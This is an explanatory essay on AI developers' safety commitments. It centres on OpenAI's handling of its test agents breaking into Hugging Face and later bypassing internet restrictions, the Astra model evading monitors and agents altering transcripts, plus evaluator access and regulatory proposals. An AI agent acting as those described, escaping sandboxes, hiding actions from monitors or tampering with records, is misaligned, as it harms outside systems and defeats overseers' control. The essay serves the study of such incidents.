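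Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish a safety framework. This may make promises harder to ignore, but a company that rewrites its framework before a promise becomes burdensome hasn't necessarily broken the law. Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy California's law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that developers will prepare one version for the law and another they really use.

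### The grades

The latest independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

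Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the panel members behind these judgements, including Stuart Russell, share the institute's concerns about AI. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Four companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the gap between them and the leaders may partly reflect how much they disclose.

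The companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades. A stricter or more lenient panel might have changed every grade, but it would probably still have put Anthropic well ahead of xAI. The two companies compete for many of the same customers and face the same American courts, so if market pressure determined how careful a company was, their grades should be closer. The gap suggests that commercial pressure leaves a company's leaders a lot of discretion over safety, which is worrying if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

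### Models that developers held back

Developers have also given up business to be cautious. In early April 2026 Anthropic finished a model called Mythos, which could find unknown security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them without human guidance. It found thousands of such flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic could have sold Mythos to everyone but gave it only to a handful of trusted organisations, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes.

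Optimists can fairly cite this case. The danger was easy to see, and Anthropic acted before any attacker could buy the model. No promise required it to act, since version 3.0 of its policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. A company can therefore be careful about risks its written policy doesn't cover, and it can also weaken a policy without immediately becoming reckless.

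But Mythos was an easier test than the ones pessimists have in mind. An attack using a model on general sale would have been a commercial disaster for Anthropic, because its customers run the same operating systems and browsers and would have been among the victims. A company that releases a model narrowly can still use it internally and build its successor, so it may lose sales but keep its lead. A narrow release also protects outsiders less when the danger comes from inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

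The government imposed some of the later restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. NDTV describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners, which the government lifted on 30 June. Both accounts describe restraint required by the government, which doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held back on its own. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

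Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to let the military use its model without restrictions. It objected to autonomous weapons and surveillance within the United States. These limits were still narrow, and a developer can keep such a promise without knowing how its model was used. Reporters later asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that the use wouldn't have crossed Anthropic's lines because a person made the final decision.

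In December, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency responded by urging immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards. The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it.

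In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They didn't announce a pause or publicly commit to stop looking for weaknesses. That may be defensible, since defenders need to know which codes are weak, but the measures they announced are a smaller sacrifice than the agency had reportedly requested.

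### How much do developers spend on safety?

Developers make few promises about resources, though these are easier to check than promises about judgement. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to that share.

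Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue at its September 2026 rate. The figure is a minimum and may leave out much of what Anthropic already spends on researchers and computing power, so it doesn't prove that the company spends too little. But a company with that much revenue could keep the promise with little effect on its finances. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

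### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices and give them roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic pledged to do so, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. These evaluators could see how a company trains its models and talk to the people responsible, instead of testing only a finished product. They could also check whether the company keeps its other promises.

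Anthropic's first choice of assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, was odd because Anthropic would pay it directly and already ran a joint business with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

In October Anthropic went much further, giving six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access.

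OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table is based on the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently |
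| METR | Misbehaviour in the largest training run in which OpenAI rewarded a model for its results | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are capable organisations doing useful work, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz is right that they don't have employee-level access. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can talk only to certain people, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman had pledged. It intends to give Transluce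 broader access in early 2027 and has tentatively agreed to a second METR assessment, so the gap could narrow.

By early December, Mowshowitz thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully kept its promise, partly because real employee-level access exposes trade secrets. On the published terms, Anthropic had come much closer. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so they may soon have less choice about keeping this kind of promise.

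### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

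Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, so he gave up money to say this. He still had shares in OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore good evidence that a well-placed employee expects commercial pressure to override safety, but not that Anthropic had already broken a promise.

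Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. The percentage is a personal estimate, and others in the field would give very different ones. His description of the company's plans is stronger evidence, because preparing them is his job and he had no obvious reason to make them sound worse than they were.

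Anthropic has openly acknowledged the commercial pressure on AI developers, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't reduce the pressure. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, the company writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes its own work as a bet that taking part is better than leaving the technology to others.

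OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October is harder to judge. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published a detailed report in August. Mikita Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable enough to monitor. Jasmine Wang had supported a petition asking the US government to slow AI development.

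Korbak says that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Both believe the real reason for their dismissal was that they pressed safety concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang's warning that remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

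OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't explain what the breach was.

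Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. A company has to protect its secrets, and OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from these employees before. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. But even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, employees who don't know what they're allowed to say will probably say much less than they're allowed to. That makes outside evaluation less useful, because evaluators often need staff to tell them where to look.

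Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later, so the worst of what he feared did not happen. But METR had asked to examine incidents inside the company, citing the Hugging Face attack as its example, and the agreement covers only one training run.

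## What did OpenAI do after its agents attacked Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's computer systems without being asked to. Hugging Face contained the damage, and OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". Optimists expect a company to learn from such an accident before a worse one happens. OpenAI's conduct over the next three months is a better test of whether it learned than its written promises, because being careful meant delaying its next model.

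### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the team's observations were.

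On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal system. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of that system and took it offline. It repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, according to its technical report. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had fixed specific weaknesses but didn't yet understand why its agents kept looking for them.

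OpenAI also had monitoring software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company ran it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, because it thought other work was riskier. It had also switched off the protections it gives customers for the tests, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

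Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that earlier tests and expert assessments had already suggested frontier models could carry out such an attack. Before disclosing the attack, OpenAI had also paused its internal use of a different model after smaller incidents, so it was able to pause a model's use when it saw a reason to.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

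OpenAI admitted its role quickly once it knew. But Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. The quick admission is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would disclose an accident nobody else had noticed.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Both groups received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and could talk to staff. METR called this an excellent precedent, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June and everything the company did after the attack.

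The outside investigators spent six days reconstructing events and relied heavily on AI to read the material, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The AI sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes, and the agents under investigation had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators could still describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but they had much less evidence for judging the company's behaviour.

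OpenAI's own report, published on 26 August, covers the whole period but concentrates on technical lessons. The company said it was still reviewing how staff had responded to the early signs. Forlini notes that the report also omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Prosecutors may eventually learn more. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

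The attack was one of many incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Two reasons to slow down

OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. Astra played no part in the attack, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

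On 18 August OpenAI described its response to both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of the response concerned reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. The table groups the measures by what prompted them.

| Measure | Prompted by | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the research model mainly responsible for the attack | The attack | OpenAI moved the model to restricted storage |
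| Pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack | Two weeks |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests in which strong models use tools | The attack | Continuing |
| Pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | The Astra finding | Until each piece of work met the rules |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | The Astra finding | Continuing |
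| Holding back the largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Both | Until 28 August |

OpenAI had already promised some of this. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the version of the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025 requires safeguards during development for models at the critical level. OpenAI kept that promise when it slowed Astra, even though doing so was inconvenient. With the two-week pause after the attack, OpenAI went further than it had promised, since a model can break into somebody's computers without reaching the critical level.

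OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a test that uses 100 chips would need roughly 20 more. The rule applies only to certain work, so the increase in the company's total computing is smaller. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### What OpenAI showed before it resumed

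OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after announcing the hold. It didn't say when the hold had begun, but even if it began the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had by then put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements itself, and the post doesn't name any outsider who checked that it had met them before the restart.

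OpenAI published more evidence about Astra, including results from a test it based on the July attack. The test set very hard tasks and gave models an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to break in during 56% of trials when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

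These are large improvements, but the first concerns a failure that OpenAI already knew about. The company had trained Astra with particular attention to staying within its permissions. The good result could mean that this training worked, or that Astra had learned to recognise this kind of trap.

Monitoring is supposed to catch the second case, and Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to misbehave, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But OpenAI had just made this kind of monitoring a central part of its response to the attack, and the monitoring is less reliable for its next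 model.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first warned about the model. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful cybersecurity features to a small group of trusted testers.

By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra was definitely at the critical level. It had said on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety framework, but it judged Astra by the existing one, so the release doesn't show whether the new framework will be stricter. The Financial Times reported around the same time that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said specialists in each danger now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI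 Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

### It happened again in September

On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's new restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

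OpenAI reacted more strongly than it had in July. It paused all training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, and gave up training the model responsible. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own test environments. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

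OpenAI had clearly improved. In July its agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led to an effective response. In September staff stopped the run within hours of an alert, and nobody reported a break-in at another company. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run in August believing its precautions were good enough, and it had missed a gap in them.

On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed other weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

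### What rivals did

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Amodei and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the letter and that their companies endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses that followed, though OpenAI had its own reasons to stop by then.

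Anthropic's first public response was less cautious than OpenAI's. It had discovered that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after it mistakenly connected them to the internet. But on 14 August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its slowdown four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles.

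About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, partly because its Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan gives no dates for the pause, so it may already have been under way when Anthropic said it didn't need one. Anthropic also built a system that automatically blocks attempts to escape a test. Since April it had moved about 150 engineers from its products to security.

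There is much less evidence about Meta. Some of its employees signed the letter, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the two companies in its headline without describing what Meta did. If Meta did speed up, OpenAI was slowing down while at least one rival gained on it, which is when competition should make caution hardest.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI says its security work caused great cost and delay to its research, but it hasn't given a figure. Work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The attack doesn't seem to have seriously hurt OpenAI's business. In August, a headline on NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* put its revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, ahead of a planned share offering.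 Sales might have been higher without the attack, but customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers.

The main commercial cost was probably the delay to Astra. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra would increase OpenAI's revenue by a tenth and that the precautions delayed it by four weeks. With annual revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI would lose about $300 million in sales, less than 1% of that revenue. It could lose much more if customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed there. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a company trying to regain the initiative, and OpenAI advertised Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. But Anthropic had also paused some of its training, which made waiting less costly for OpenAI.

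### Correction or luck?

An optimist can say that commercial caution worked. No law forced OpenAI to pause, yet it paused twice, the second time more quickly and more broadly. It had good business reasons to do so, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thought the pause could be a guide for handling future safety concerns.

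However, OpenAI faced other pressures besides commercial caution. State prosecutors were asking for evidence, and both companies were going through a voluntary federal review of their models. Altman said that OpenAI had always intended to slow down if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered.

Pessimists can point out that OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings and did little about the underlying problem until its agents attacked Hugging Face. It extended its monitoring to these tests only after the attack, though doing so earlier would have cost a small fraction of what it spends on computing. Like Boeing, OpenAI could pay for the harm but had misjudged the danger.

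The first failure was also mild, for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI's precautions. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and the technology company they broke into noticed the intrusion and could repair its systems. The same abilities could have done far more harm in a hospital's network. The case is good evidence that a developer will respond to a visible accident it survives, and that it may need a second accident to find out what it missed the first time. We can learn little from it about a system that hides its behaviour until it can do irreversible damage.

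Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted predictable, industry-wide slowdowns that outsiders could verify. In August, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when to start again.

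## What would stricter precautions demand, and at what cost?

Unlike OpenAI, reactor owners and aircraft makers can't decide for themselves when their precautions are good enough. Regulators tell them roughly how rare the worst accidents must be and expect evidence that theirs will be rarer than that.

### How much risk other industries may take

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks for a reactor are a chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year and a chance of a large early release of radioactive material below 1 in 100,000 a year. Among 100 reactors that only just met both benchmarks, serious core damage would occur about once a century and a large early release about once every thousand years.

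American and European rules for large aircraft require any failure that would destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. They derived this figure from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million hours. Faults in the plane's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a plane had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate among them.

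Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, has a criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 500 may happen at most once in 50,000 years. For the death of all 8 billion people alive, the limit is

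(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 1.25 in a trillion a year.

The regulator had single industrial sites in mind, not human extinction, and 8 billion deaths is 160 million times as many as 50. The result also depends heavily on how fast the limit falls as deaths rise. Under Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites, it falls 100-fold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Applying that rule to the British starting point would give a limit another 160 million times lower. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet permanently ruins humanity's future at about one in a million per century, which is still 8,000 times the milder British limit. The limit illustrates how strictly regulators treat large accidents, but no AI developer could show that it had met such a standard.

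### Estimates of AI catastrophe

People who build and study AI give estimates that are many millions of times higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, collects several of them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In a survey of researchers that year, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% and Hubinger's of more than 10% within a decade are in the same range.

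Professional forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a forecaster with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Both groups answered before most of the recent progress in AI.

The table spreads the estimates that have a date evenly over the years they cover.

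| Estimate of extinction from AI | Rough chance per year | Multiple of the extrapolated British limit |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 40 million |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 300 million |
| Hubinger, more than 10% within a decade | More than 1% | More than 8 billion |

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should ignore numbers like these. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because millions of cars have crashed. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits and can count craters. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases and no tested theory of how it would happen, so their percentages are hunches, even when stated precisely.

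Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and cause human extinction. They had a theory they could use to check, and they calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. Nobody can do a similar calculation to find out whether training will give an AI system dangerous aims.

Aircraft regulators have a milder form of this problem with software. Nobody can count the errors left in a program, so regulators require a more rigorous development process the more harm an error could do, rather than asking manufacturers for the probability of an error. Even the one-in-a-billion rule therefore covers only failures whose probability engineers know how to calculate.

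The lack of a tested model undermines low estimates as much as high ones. An optimist who puts the risk at one in a million has no better evidence than Hubinger has for 10%. The comparison with other industries still supports a narrower point, because it uses the developers' own beliefs. An airline executive who thought a new plane had a 10% chance of killing everybody on board would probably not seek permission to fly it, and would not get it. Scher and colleagues conclude that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that governments should halt progress towards superintelligence. But showing that a particular remedy would lower the risk requires a separate argument, however high the estimate.

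### Thresholds and safety cases

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a way to use numerical risk estimates without trusting them too much. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, a rule might forbid any model that adds more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as help a beginner make a nerve agent. Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, because abilities are easier to test than probabilities.

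Koessler and colleagues recommend first choosing an acceptable level of risk, then using it to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. They don't think risk estimates are good enough yet to be the only basis for a release decision. Their approach is sensible, and it would at least make a developer write down how much risk it considers acceptable. But a developer that set the level without outside input would still have reason to count its own losses and leave out most of the public's.

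A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, not just work through the regulator's checklist, and it may not operate until the regulator accepts the explanation.

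Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be capable enough, but the developer's controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it can be trusted not to try.
- AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The argument from weakness was easy to make for the chatbots of 2023 and gets harder with every new model. The argument from control depends on monitoring, which OpenAI's Astra sometimes evaded when researchers told it to. To argue that a system is trustworthy, a developer has to distinguish good aims from good behaviour under observation. The argument from AI advisers requires a safety case for the advisers themselves. Safety cases will therefore be hardest to write for the systems that most need them. Under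 a strict rule, a developer would have to wait until it could write one, which might take years.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British military plane, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar worry about making AI risk reports compulsory. He likes the reports that companies publish now, but doesn't know how to write a requirement that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't satisfy only on paper if it wanted to.

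### Who decides, and who can stop a developer?

Governments and companies have proposed measures ranging from voluntary audits to a worldwide halt. The table compares what each would require or forbid, and who would make the final decision.

| Measure | What it requires or forbids | Who judges safety | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Requires internal checks and an outside audit; forbids no model | The company and an auditor it chooses | Nobody |
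| Industry standards body | Requires whatever its members agree on | The members | The members, or a regulator behind them |
| Amodei's three steps | Require resident evaluators, then common limits on pace, then talks with rival states | Evaluators at first, later governments | Each company at first, later governments |
| Amodei's five principles | Forbid models that pose an unacceptable risk, and full self-improvement | Government agencies or testers they license | Government |
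| Licensing | Forbids powerful models without approval in advance | A licensing agency | The same agency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbids superintelligence, and pauses advanced AI until rules exist | A new federal department | The US government, with prison terms |
| MIRI's international agreement | Forbids large training runs everywhere | A coalition led by the US and China | Member states, with inspections and sanctions |

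Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

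Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. A bigger weakness is that outside evaluators assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak control meets that standard. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the promises into law later. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, welcomed the document as a path towards self-regulation. His *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

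The six companies also agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards, an arrangement that could grow into a proper standards body. American stockbrokers have FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules, inspects its members and can bar them from the business. It works partly because brokers have to join and a federal agency supervises it. Chemical companies did not have to join their industry's Responsible Care programme, and no federal agency supervised it. The AI companies' meetings are so far closer to the chemical industry's model, though engineers who run the models might write better technical standards than a legislature would.

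### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that prompted the other chief executives to endorse a slowdown, proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since partly done. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Access for evaluators comes first because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. The second step needs the government's help because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law.

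By the end of November, Amodei wanted the government to do much more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he would put into law:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
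- Every frontier developer would have to admit resident evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent recursive self-improvement without people taking part.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Adding the power to block training and internal use is important because the attack on Hugging Face came from models in testing, and a rule that covered only commercial releases would not have applied to them.

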